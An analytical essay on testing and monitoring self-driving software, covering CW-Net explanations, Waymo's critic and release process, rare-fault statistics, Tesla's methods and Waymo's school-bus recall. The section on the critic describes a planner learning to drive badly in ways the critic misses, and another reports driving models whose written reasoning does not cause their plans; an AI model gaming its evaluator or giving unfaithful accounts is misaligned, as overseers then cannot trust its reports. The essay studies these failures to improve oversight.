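Suppose a backup system stops the car in 99 out of 100 encounters in which the planner would have hit a cyclist. If the planner fails in only one encounter in 100, and the two fail independently, the car hits a cyclist once in 10,000 encounters. If the planner ignores every cyclist, the car hits one once in 100 encounters. If a tester stages 50 encounters, the chance of seeing no collision is 99.5% with the good planner and still about 61% with the one that ignores cyclists. The tester will therefore probably approve a car that hits cyclists a hundred times as often as it would with the good planner.

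Reliability also matters more in such a car because the backup is the only protection left. If a dirty sensor or a higher speed weakened it, that would lead directly to a collision.

Testers can detect this without switching off the backup on the road. They can record which component ordered each stop and check whether the planner's original path, before the backup changed it, would have hit anything. They can also replay the encounter in simulation with the backup disabled. The timing of the braking also helps, since a planner that responds to a cyclist should normally start slowing well before an emergency system does. Any car with a runtime check, including Waymo's, needs this kind of record because its planner can get worse for some time before the car as a whole does.

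### How much a concept's name can be trusted

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful. In one sense this is right for the version that feeds concepts into the score, because the score depends only on those concepts. But whether a concept's name describes what its value responds to depends on how well the classifier works.

On scenes kept out of training, the classifier in the preprint had a mean accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23% (the share of its positive answers that are correct) and a recall of 77% (the share of real cases that it finds). If 30 scenes in a test set show a car approaching a stopped vehicle, a classifier with these figures finds about 23 of them and wrongly gives the same label to about 77 other scenes.

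False positives are useful to an engineer when they affect the driving, as in the cone test, but they mislead anyone who reads the screen as a description of the road. The reward layer uses the units' values but not their names, so a unit named "approaching stopped vehicle" may also respond to a bend or a narrow lane. The screen would then show "approaching stopped vehicle" at every bend where the car slowed, and the unit's value would have helped cause the braking each time.

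Even when CW-Net correctly indicates that a scene resembles training scenes with a stopped vehicle, it can't show why, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. Their earlier method compared the current situation with recorded examples, which an engineer could check for common features. They suggest combining the two methods, which seems sensible for finding proxies, since an engineer needs to know both the type of situation and the features that triggered the match.

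CW-Net also explains only the choice between candidate paths. If the generator produces no path that drives on, the car will stop whatever the concepts are. The team dropped a fourth road case because they traced the fault to the path generator. The three published cases therefore suited the method to some extent, and they don't indicate what share of unexplained stops it could explain.

If a company uses CW-Net only as a diagnostic tool, explanations of the wrapped planner are indirect evidence about the original, because the new reward layer learned to make the same choices as the old one but may reach them differently. Putting the wrapped planner in the company's cars would remove this problem, and the nearly unchanged driving scores are a good reason to consider doing so.

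### From one safety driver to 120 people online

A single safety driver's change of mind is weak evidence that explanations help people, so Kenny and colleagues showed the three situations to 120 people online. One group received CW-Net's explanations and the other received generic ones of similar difficulty. Both groups rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first impression, for example that the cone had made the car stop. Agreement averaged 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a large difference compared with the spread of individual answers.

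The result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the question was rather easy. People who have just read that the car stopped because of a supposed vehicle ahead will be less inclined to blame a cone. A harder test would show them a new situation and ask what the car will do next. The version published in *Nature* in September 2026 seems to come closer to this. MIT News reports larger online studies that used situations recorded on Las Vegas roads. It says the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, but gives no figures.

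MIT News also reports that the team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples. This figure may not be comparable with the preprint's training sets of 0.5 million and 3 million scenes, because each scene comes with many candidate paths. When Kenny and colleagues count every combination of scene and path, those sets contain 70.5 million and 423 million examples. If the 130 million figure also counts combinations, it could represent fewer than a million scenes. Neither MIT News nor Tomov gives a new accuracy figure for the concepts, so their accounts give no reason to assume that the concept names have become more reliable.

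The planner was an earlier experimental version with what Tomov calls "notable gaps", so its faults are not evidence about Motional's current robotaxis. The study is more valuable for its method. The team identified a possible cause by looking inside the planner, changed the scene to test the obvious alternative explanation, and checked which component had stopped the car.

### Explanations in words

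Some newer planners use vision-language models, which process both images and text, to write out what they are about to do and why before they produce a path. A sentence such as "slowing for the cyclist on the right" is easier to understand than a row of percentages, and it can include things that aren't on a fixed list of concepts. However, Tomov warns that natural-language explanations may be inaccurate. In CW-Net the score has to pass through the concepts, whereas a language-based planner can often compute its path from the images and the car's own motion, regardless of the explanation it wrote.

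Xie, Kong and colleagues built the DriveBench benchmark to test whether vision-language models base their answers about driving scenes on what the cameras show (*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, 2025). They questioned 12 models, using clear images, damaged images or no images. The models often gave plausible answers even without images, by drawing on general knowledge and hints in the questions. A convincing answer is therefore poor evidence that the model used the picture. The experiment did not measure how a car would drive.

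*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether driving models' plans depend on the reasoning they write out. The researchers trained vision-language models to write their reasoning and then plan a path, and measured how the plans changed when different kinds of information were removed. Removing the written reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them a lot. The reasoning in these models seems to have been mostly a by-product, while the plans relied on the same kind of input that let a network without cameras do so well on nuScenes.

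Developers can train a planner so that its stated reasoning matches its driving more closely. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a planner that learned from written explanations linking driving decisions to their causes. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when its stated action agreed with its path. NVIDIA reports that this raised consistency between reasoning and action by 37%. The improvement matters because a stated action, such as stopping, helps people predict what the car will do only if the car then does it.

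But a written explanation can match the car's path without giving the cause. At the traffic cone, "stopping for the cone" would have matched the car's behaviour perfectly and still been wrong. Testers can check a written explanation with the same test that exposed the safety driver's mistake, by removing the object it mentions and seeing whether the car still stops. They can also replace the sentence while keeping the images the same. If the path doesn't change, the planner was not using the sentence.

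In a Waymo log of a pedestrian detected behind a bus, an unexpected cue proved valid. Feet visible under a bus, for instance, would be a good reason to slow down, even if a passenger saw only the bus and took the slowing for phantom braking. Training the planner to ignore such a cue would make the car more dangerous, so before changing anything, an engineer should repeat the scene with the same bus and nobody behind it. If the car still slows, it may be reacting to the bus itself.

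## How Waymo watches its fleet and corrects the driving software

The Motional team investigated its puzzling stops one at a time on a closed course. Waymo's driverless taxis cover more than 4 million miles a week, by the company's count, which is too much driving to investigate that way. Waymo instead uses software to pick out bad driving and a repeating cycle to correct it.

Waymo described its correction cycle in December 2025. An automated critic flags bad driving in the fleet's records. Waymo then generates better versions of the same moments, trains the driving software on them and tests the result in simulation. If the new version passes a safety review, Waymo sends it to the cars, and the critic reviews the new driving records. In *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, Jones (2025) described the publication as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents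 involving pets. Waymo's account is plausible but has no outside confirmation, and nearly all other public information about the cycle also comes from the company.

A hypothetical fault helps to find the weak points in this process. Suppose a planner has learned to stop for flashing hazard lights as a proxy for a blocked lane, because the two usually appeared together in its training recordings. Now and then, one of the cars stops in the road beside a delivery van parked in a driveway with its hazard lights flashing.

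### Flagging the stop

The critic is a set of trained models. Large ones analyse driving in detail and produce examples for training smaller ones, which need little enough computing power to run on the fleet's records. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the critic checks for safety, obedience to traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking. Feedback from riders and neighbours also enters the cycle.

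The critic may fail to flag even a car stopped in a clear lane, because Waymo adapts its driving software, simulator and critic from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. The company presents this as a strength, and knowledge of the road that helps one of them should help the others. But a misleading association can spread in the same way. If the critic also treats hazard lights as a good reason to stop, it will rate the stop beside the van as sensible, and the correction cycle will never begin.

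### Finding similar moments and labelling them

Engineers need more than a single example of a stop to train the software. Waymo (2020) described Content Search, a tool developed with Google Research that finds almost any object in the cars' driving records. It uses technology similar to the search in Google Photos, and at the time it covered 20 million miles of driving. Waymo now also uses automatic labelling programs to sort the data it extracts.

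A search returns only what the engineer asks for. The safety driver in the Motional study blamed a traffic cone, and an engineer who believed that would have collected hundreds of examples of cones. For the van, the engineer should retrieve encounters where the cars drove past as well as those where they stopped, because a search limited to stops can't show which features make stopping more likely. If the cars stopped at one in 100 vans with flashing lights and at none of 10,000 vans without them, the engineer would have good reason to suspect the lights.

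The labels can also be wrong. If the labelling program marks every van with flashing lights as an obstacle in the lane, retraining will strengthen the habit, just as openpilot learned to follow its faulty labels.

### Retraining on a better example

For each flagged event, Waymo generates a better alternative for the planner to learn from. In the van example, the alternative would be a path that continues past the van at normal speed.

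The new path corrects the action but doesn't include the reason for it. The retrained planner may learn to ignore vans in driveways but still stop for a car with its hazard lights flashing in a parking bay. It may also learn to give hazard lights less weight everywhere and then slow down too late for a van that is blocking the lane, which is worse than the original fault. To prevent this, engineers can add examples of blocked lanes, some with flashing lights and some without, so that only the blockage reliably predicts the stop.

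### Testing the repair in simulation

Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can start from a real event and then generate its own camera and lidar data. The new version of the driving software drives in this closed-loop simulation, and the critic checks whether the repair worked.

A fault can appear fixed in simulation because the simulator failed to reproduce its trigger. If the generated video shows the van but smears its flashing lights into a steady glow, both the new planner and the old one will drive past. Engineers can guard against this by running the old software in the same simulation first. If the old software doesn't stop for the van, a pass by the new software doesn't show that the fault is fixed. Waymo does not say whether it requires this check.

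The simulator would also suit counterfactual tests. Waymo's engineers can change the weather and time of day with text prompts, and can control other road users and traffic lights. Switching off the van's hazard lights and changing nothing else would test the suspected cause directly. Waymo presents these controls as a way to create varied scenes and doesn't mention using them to look for proxies.

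Repairs can break other things, so developers rerun a collection of old tests on each new version, which they call regression testing. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, recommends adding failures from the road to this collection. The scene with the van would then stay in the collection, and a later version that began stopping there again would fail the test. But if engineers also train on the same scene, the planner can pass by learning that particular driveway. Engineers should therefore keep some of the retrieved van scenes out of the training data.

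### Deciding on a release

Waymo reviews major software updates, new service areas and new vehicles in the same way, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria. They all work for Waymo. Several of the criteria concern process, such as whether engineers have dealt with every known bug, while others measure driving. Four of them could pick up the needless stops beside vans:

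| Criterion | What Waymo examines | When a needless stop would count |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers and earlier versions | If it caused a crash or a near miss |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, compared with set targets | Always, if Waymo recognises it as improper |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and rates of violations | If stopping there broke a traffic rule |
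| Field safety | New sources of risk in the working fleet | If monitoring or a complaint brought it up |

Even the criterion for impeded progress might not reveal the fault. Suppose the fleet makes one improper stop every 20,000 miles for all sorts of reasons, or 200 in a week of 4 million miles. That total would typically vary by about 14 in either direction by chance, so two extra stops beside vans would be too few to notice. Needless honking might not be counted at all, since none of the twelve criteria mentions the horn, although traffic rules on its use could cover it.

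Each evaluation method has an owner at Waymo who reports on the new software version. A steering committee of senior leaders uses these reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to release the version. The criteria have no fixed ranking, and Favarò and colleagues write that no single one is sufficient. However, a single event can block a release, and they say this has happened. *In the Driver's Seat* found that other companies also combine measurements with engineering judgement, and that there is no universal threshold.

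This is a sensible way to handle risks that can't be added up into one number. But outsiders can't tell how strict the review is, because Waymo did not publish the targets in this account of its criteria.

When the board approves a new version, it can also introduce it gradually across the fleet, cap its total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where conditions are less familiar. Teams monitor the first cars to run it more closely and compare their driving with the predictions. If they find a serious problem, Waymo can suspend part or all of the service.

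### Once in two million miles

Suppose the stop beside the van happens once in 2 million miles on average. If r is the rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without seeing it is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

In a test of 100,000 miles, the expected number of stops, rn, is 0.05, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would make the same mistake about twice a week. That mileage is consistent with Waymo's reported driverless total, which rose from 220.6 million miles through March 2026 to 271.3 million through June, an average of about 3.9 million a week.

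A clean test still puts a limit on how common a fault can be. The limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

If the cars drive n miles without a particular fault, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n per mile. For 100,000 miles, that limit is one event in about 33,000 miles, which would still allow 120 a week across the fleet. To show that a fault occurs less than once in 2 million miles, the cars have to drive 6 million miles without it.

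The same calculation applies after a repair. If the repair did nothing, the fleet would still have a 14% chance of getting through a week without a single stop beside a van (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). It takes a week and a half, or 6 million miles, to bring that chance down to 5%. If only 5% of the fleet has the new version, those cars drive 200,000 miles a week and need 30 weeks to cover the same distance, so a gradual release is nearly useless for confirming the repair of a rare fault. It still protects well against a new fault that occurs every 10,000 miles, because that fault would appear about 20 times in the first week, while most of the fleet still ran the old software.

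All of this assumes that somebody notices each event. If the critic detects only half of the needless stops, 6 million miles without a flag is no stronger evidence than 3 million miles known to contain no needless stops. False alarms also make the real stops harder to find. With one false flag per 1,000 miles, reviewers would have to pick out two real stops from about 4,000 flags a week.

Mileage is a poor measure of testing for a fault with a specific trigger. Suppose the cars pass a van with flashing lights in a driveway once every 20,000 miles, and stop needlessly for one in 100 of them. A 100,000-mile test would include about five such vans and would probably miss the fault. If engineers instead run 300 different recordings of such vans in simulation and the car never stops needlessly, they can be 95% confident that it does so for fewer than 1% of them. The cars would have to drive about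 6 million miles to pass that many vans on the road, though the simulation is only a fair substitute if it reproduces the lights properly and the engineers have identified the right trigger. Being able to test a fault this way is the main practical reason to find out what triggers it.

The calculation also assumes that the software and its surroundings stay the same. A fault that is rare on city streets can be constant in a depot, as the honking was. And when a company changes its software substantially, the miles driven by the old version may no longer count. Phil Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in an interview with Yoshida for *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that a robotaxi rebuilt around a single network is a completely different vehicle, and that claims to carry over the old safety record are suspect. Favarò and colleagues do use data from earlier versions,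 but only from those whose behaviour they consider still relevant. They and Koopman therefore disagree about how much a change of software alters behaviour, and outsiders have no data to judge this.

### What the runtime check can stop

Finding and correcting a fault takes time, so a car also needs protection while the fault is still in its software. Waymo says its runtime system checks each path the planner proposes against physical limits and traffic law.

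Waymo doesn't publish those limits, but the physics of a simple case is easy to work out. A car is travelling at 13 metres per second (29 mph), with a pedestrian standing in its lane 20 metres ahead. The planner proposes carrying on at the same speed for another second, which would leave 7 metres. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs

13² / (2 × 8) ≈ 10.6 metres

to stop. By the end of that second, no amount of braking could prevent a collision, so the check has to reject the path now. It doesn't matter whether the planner relied on a proxy, misjudged the distance or had never met such a scene.

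By contrast, the needless stop beside the van would probably pass the check, because the car stops in its own lane, hits nothing and may break no law. A limit on hard braking wouldn't help much, since one strict enough to prevent most needless stops would also prevent emergency stops. The check wouldn't catch a needless honk either, because honking isn't part of the path.

Letting the check overrule stops that look unnecessary would be dangerous, because if it failed to detect a child in front of the van, it would make the car drive forward. It is usually better to address needless stops through training and release targets. The exception is on fast roads, where a stationary car may cause a crash. Waymo therefore assesses stops near high-speed routes separately under its criterion for impeded progress.

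Research on similar systems also focuses on danger. *EvoEye* (2026) tests a learned monitor on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, when a car cuts in on a highway and at a junction without a protected turn. It compares the monitor with fixed rules such as time to collision, the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. It scores each method on how well it detects impending safety violations, so a needless stop would count only if it led to one.

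Checking a path against traffic law is harder than checking it against physics, because the software must determine which rule applies. It could reject a rolling stop if the stop sign were in its map or camera data. Waymo's cars have passed stopped school buses, so some illegal paths do get through.

The check may also be less independent than its name suggests. According to Waymo, the part of the foundation model that generates the car's path also produces signals for validating that path. If the model misses a pedestrian, the planner and the check may both act as if nobody were there. Waymo does not say what other information the check receives. A check that works well can also hide a planner's faults, as Motional's backup did in the case of the cyclist.

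### When the critic is wrong

A learned critic is itself a proxy for good driving. It scores driving by the criteria it learned in training, which may differ from what passengers and neighbours want.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 needless stops and the critic detects 900 of them. Engineers retrain the planner until the critic flags none. If retraining doesn't affect the other 100, the critic's count falls by 100% but the real number falls by only 90%. The critic can't detect the remaining stops, so running it again won't help.

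Waymo also uses the critic in reinforcement learning, which makes the problem more serious. A planner rewarded for avoiding flags may learn to drive well, or to drive badly in ways the critic doesn't flag. Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework", but a critic built from the same foundation model as the driving software removes only part of that risk.

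Waymo says it never relies on the critic alone to make a decision. Engineers review the most complex cases, and the company bases release decisions on several kinds of evidence and expert judgement. Favarò and colleagues add that the team that writes the case for the system's safety is separate from the people who run the evaluations, and that another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. This separation should catch some mistakes, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

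Crash records are the strongest evidence that doesn't depend on the critic, since a crash that injures somebody counts whether or not a model flagged it. In September 2026 Waymo reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 270 million miles. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes its data and methods. If the figure is roughly right, the cycle can't be missing many faults that injure people. The figure is very weak evidence about faults that don't lead to crashes, such as a car that stops beside a van once in 2 million miles and is never hit.

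To find faults of that kind, reviewers have to look at events that the critic passed. If they examined 300 randomly chosen stops that the critic had rated as sensible and found none needless, the 3/n rule would put the share of needless stops among those rated sensible below 1%. Favarò and colleagues mention reviewing selected samples of events for compliance with traffic rules, but they don't say whether the samples include driving that the critic approved.

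### One network or separate layers

Companies disagree about whether the car should have a separate check. They differ less than their slogans suggest, because Waymo also trains its components together. Waymo objects to what it calls pure end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor readings into steering and acceleration with no independent check on its output.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* quotes Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, as saying that such systems "are not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He argues that even the largest AI models still make things up, and that a car can't undo a mistake by refreshing the page. Waymo has not published the tests behind this conclusion. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour the company with the longest record.

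Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, has argued the opposite at two research workshops. "It's very hard to code what humans want," he said in June 2026 in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026, machine transcript). One of his examples is a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through it or go round it in the oncoming lane. Going round is better when the view ahead is clear, but a rule against entering the oncoming lane would forbid it. In another example, some chickens want to cross the road, while some geese are content to sit on it. A perception stage that reports only "bird" does not pass that difference on to the planner.

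He also argues that separate modules lead to a "whack-a-mole problem", in which fixing one thing breaks another. Wayve, a British developer, makes a similar bet. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, is convinced that one large network would outperform modular, hand-coded systems, according to *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a summary of an interview with him by the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

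In an October 2025 post, reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Elluswamy conceded that modular systems "may be easier to develop and debug in the beginning". He also acknowledged that a network with about 2 billion pieces of input and two outputs could learn to rely on proxies, such as braking because tree branches are shaking, and he called learning the correct causes incredibly challenging. He offered the branches as an illustration and did not say that a Tesla had ever braked for them.

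Mauricio Muñoz, an engineer at the research centre AI Sweden, told Yoshida that a single network is more prone to such shortcuts than a modular one, whose parts have smaller jobs and are easier for engineers to inspect. That is plausible, but modular planners have them too, and the published experiments don't show which design has more. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor whom Yoshida also interviewed, suspected that a switch to end-to-end learning had caused Waymo cars to turn into oncoming traffic. This is only an inference, and Waymo did not confirm such a switch.

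Elluswamy's puddle is a good argument against writing the planner by hand, but a weaker one against a runtime check, which only has to reject terrible paths, not choose the best one. A check that strictly enforced lane markings would block the sensible detour, but one that tested whether an oncoming car could arrive in time to collide would allow it if none could. Tesla's cars carry two computers, each with a copy of the network, and the copies cross-check each other. This protects against a failed chip, but not against a learned fault such as braking for branches, because both copies would have it.

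The two companies' safety figures don't show which design is better. Elluswamy says that Tesla's system is twice as safe as manual driving in a Tesla over more than 10 billion miles, but most of its cars have a person supervising who can prevent a crash, while Waymo's figures come from cars with nobody at the wheel. I think an independent check is clearly worth having for faults that could lead to a collision. Both designs still depend on finding and training away the faults that cause needless stops.

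### How Tesla looks for faults

Tesla's cycle begins with cars that people are driving. The fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), far more than the company can store. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) explains how Tesla selects what to keep. Some cars save a recording when a set condition occurs, and small networks detect particular situations. Tesla also looks for moments when its model predicted wrongly.

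If the model is predicting the driver's next action, this comparison should be good at finding needless stops. When the model predicts braking beside the flashing van and the person drives on, the car saves the moment. But the comparison can't find a habit that the model shares with people. If the model predicts rolling past the stop sign at an empty junction and the person does so, there is no disagreement to record.

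When the car does something wrong, engineers look at the network's other outputs, such as the objects, road edges and traffic lights it detected, or an explanation in words. Elluswamy says that only the steering and acceleration matter in the car. The other outputs help to locate a fault if the same cause affects them. If the network correctly detects a clear lane but stops the car anyway, engineers can rule out a falsely detected obstacle in the lane, but they still don't know why the car stopped.

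Tesla then trains a new version and replays old failures in a simulator, a network that generates the video from all eight cameras in response to what the driving software does. In one case from the 2026 talk, an earlier version had passed too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, and the person in the car intervened. In a simulation of the same scene, the newer version gave the pedestrian more room. Engineers can also alter a recording, for instance by making a car in the next lane cut in.

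The replay is reasonable evidence that the new version handles that scene better, but it can't show what the software is responding to. A car that had learned to keep away from the edge of dark roads would also pass. Engineers could check for this by removing the pedestrian, running the scene again and seeing whether the car still keeps away from the edge. Elluswamy's examples of altered scenes add dangers, which is the right way to look for collisions, but to find a car that reacts to the wrong thing, engineers would have to remove the danger.

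## Waymo's passing of stopped school buses, before and after the repair

Outsiders can seldom check whether a company has repaired its driving software, but they could in Austin, Texas, because the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses to film vehicles that pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The cameras repeatedly caught Waymo's cars in the autumn of 2025, and continued to catch them after Waymo updated its whole fleet in November.

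A US school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped while the bus shows these signals.

### Nineteen videos

Federal regulators first took up the problem because of an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when an empty Waymo came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It paused, drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) called earlier incidents of this kind highly likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

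The Austin school district released 19 videos of violations, which FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Waymo had assured the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers wrote on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened since that assurance. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo refused the lawyers' demand that it stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon.

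Those five violations may not count against the update, because some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 videos dates from 14 November. A fair test of the repair would count only violations from 17 November onward.

### The cause Waymo gave

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars, explaining the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, then changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car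 drove on to get out of the way.

The November update stopped the cars from prioritizing this courtesy over remaining stopped for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo added that the update included other improvements around school buses, but did not describe them.

This cause is *stated by the developer*. As with the honking, Waymo built the feature on purpose, and it activated in the wrong situation. Training may well have shaped the new predictions, but Waymo did not say so. No public document shows that the cars had learned to rely on a proxy.

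Waymo's explanation also does not cover every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. At least seven of Austin's cases therefore had another cause, or Waymo had not yet matched them to this one. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations between May 2025 and January 2026, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). That period begins three months before the release Waymo blamed, although Blad does not date the individual cases.

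### After the update

On 1 December a Waymo passed an Austin bus while students were boarding. The district said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* that the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute.

Early that month the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers, and they worked together for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's bus service, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

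On 19 December, the cameras filmed a Waymo that slowed down but did not come to a complete stop while an adult and a child were crossing the street in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. That brought Austin's total to at least 22 violations, with children visible in seven of the videos. Two more, on 12 and 14 January 2026, brought it to 24.

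The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, opened its own investigation on 23 January. Its preliminary findings on the 12 January case, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe a different failure from the one in the recall. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

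The car waited for the agent's answer and moved after receiving the wrong one, so the agent's mistake very probably caused it to go. This is an inference, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The software also contributed, because it could not determine without help whether the signals were on.

Another Waymo passed a bus on 25 March, and the NTSB added the case to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after the update was complete. In Austin's count, 19 of the 24 violations happened before then, so NHTSA presumably has incidents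 from other cities or from Waymo's records.

### Did the update help?

Waymo told The Independent in January that it had seen "material improvement in our performance since our software update". Austin's figures are not enough to tell whether this is true. The cameras recorded 19 violations in about twelve and a half weeks, or 1.5 a week. Between 17 November and mid-January, they recorded five violations in roughly five weeks of school, allowing for holidays, or about one a week.

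If the update had changed nothing, the expected number of violations would be 7.5, and chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in four. The expected number would be 2.8 if the update completely fixed the fault in the recall, all 12 linked citations came from Austin, and the other seven violations had causes the update did not address. Chance would then produce five or more about one time in seven. The observed five is therefore consistent with either case. Waymo could test the update much better by counting how often its cars met a stopped bus and how often they passed it, but it has not published those numbers.

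In reply to the recall query, Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026. If its cars had still been passing one stopped Austin bus a week, it would have received about 20 citations in the 20 or so weeks of school up to early November. If the company's count is right and the cars still drive during bus hours, some change probably reduced the violations. It may have been later software, better answers from remote staff, or routes that avoid bus stops.

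A citation count also leaves out events that nobody reports. Waymo's own monitoring found what the company considers the first case of the recalled fault, on 22 September 2025, and that case led to no citation.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all before reaching it. A car that stops and then goes could have learned that stopping once is enough, or it could be clearing the way for the bus, as Waymo described. The two cases look the same from outside, but the car's records would differ.

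| Possible cause of a violation after the update | What the car's records would show | What to change in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| The car still tries to clear the way for the bus | It recognised the signals but predicted that the bus was about to move | Make the prediction say that the bus will stay |
| The software missed the signals | It found a bus but classed its lights and arm as inactive | The light pattern or the daylight, with the same bus |
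| The planner learned to go on a misleading cue, such as other cars passing | It recognised the signals, predicted no conflict and planned to go anyway | Remove the other cars |
| Remote staff gave a wrong answer | The car asked, received "No" and then moved | Change the answer to "Yes" |

Different incidents may have different causes, so the tester has to repeat these counterfactual tests for each one.

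As with rolling stops, the cars could also have learned to pass stopped school buses from human drivers. Drivers in Austin do this illegally a little over 7,000 times a year, so recordings of ordinary driving may include examples. A replay would not distinguish this cause from other faults in the planner, so engineers would have to retrain without those examples to tell them apart. No source reports that engineers found such examples in Waymo's training data.

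In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for most of the records needed to explain the incidents. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covered the software version for each incident, the time of any request for remote help, and video synchronised with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. NHTSA also asked Waymo to explain each decision. The causes of the later incidents were still unresolved when NHTSA began its recall query eleven months later.

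### Why a patch can miss

The November update made staying stopped the priority when a bus has its lights flashing or its arm extended. The software can apply that priority only if it registers that the signals are on. If it misread the lights, or a remote agent reported that they were off, the new priority would not apply. The update could therefore have worked as Waymo intended and still not have prevented the violation of 12 January.

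When a car has learned the fault, engineers usually patch it with new training examples, which can miss the situations in which the car fails. Waymo described the session in the parking lot as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that it was looking for situations its existing data had missed. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software fails on an unusual flashing pattern found on 5% of buses. If the seven buses are a random sample, the chance that none of them has the pattern is 0.95⁷, or about 70%, in which case engineers would retrain the software only on buses it already handled correctly.

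The Atlanta car came from a side street, and the car on 12 January was in an oncoming lane with other traffic going past. Seven buses in a lot can reproduce those positions, but probably not the children and impatient drivers around the buses. A retrained policy might also learn to stop for buses only in surroundings like the lot, much as Waymo's first honking patch worked in the car park but not in the cul-de-sac next to it.

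The scenes that engineers keep out of training should therefore include different bus models, light patterns and approach directions. Engineers also need to test for each cause separately. If two causes each produce ten violations a month, removing one cuts the total from twenty to ten. Someone who sees only the total might conclude that the repair halved the violations from both causes, when it removed one cause entirely.

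### What a crash rate can show

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). It also pointed out that none of the school bus incidents involved a collision.

This is relevant to whether the cars are safer than people overall, but it is almost no evidence of how they behave around school buses. Suppose one illegal pass in 10,000 injures a child. The 24 passes in Austin would then be expected to cause 0.0024 injuries. Even 2,400 passes would add only about a quarter of an injury, which nobody could detect in the fleet's crash figures. The overall rate could therefore keep improving even if the cars illegally passed school buses a hundred times as often.

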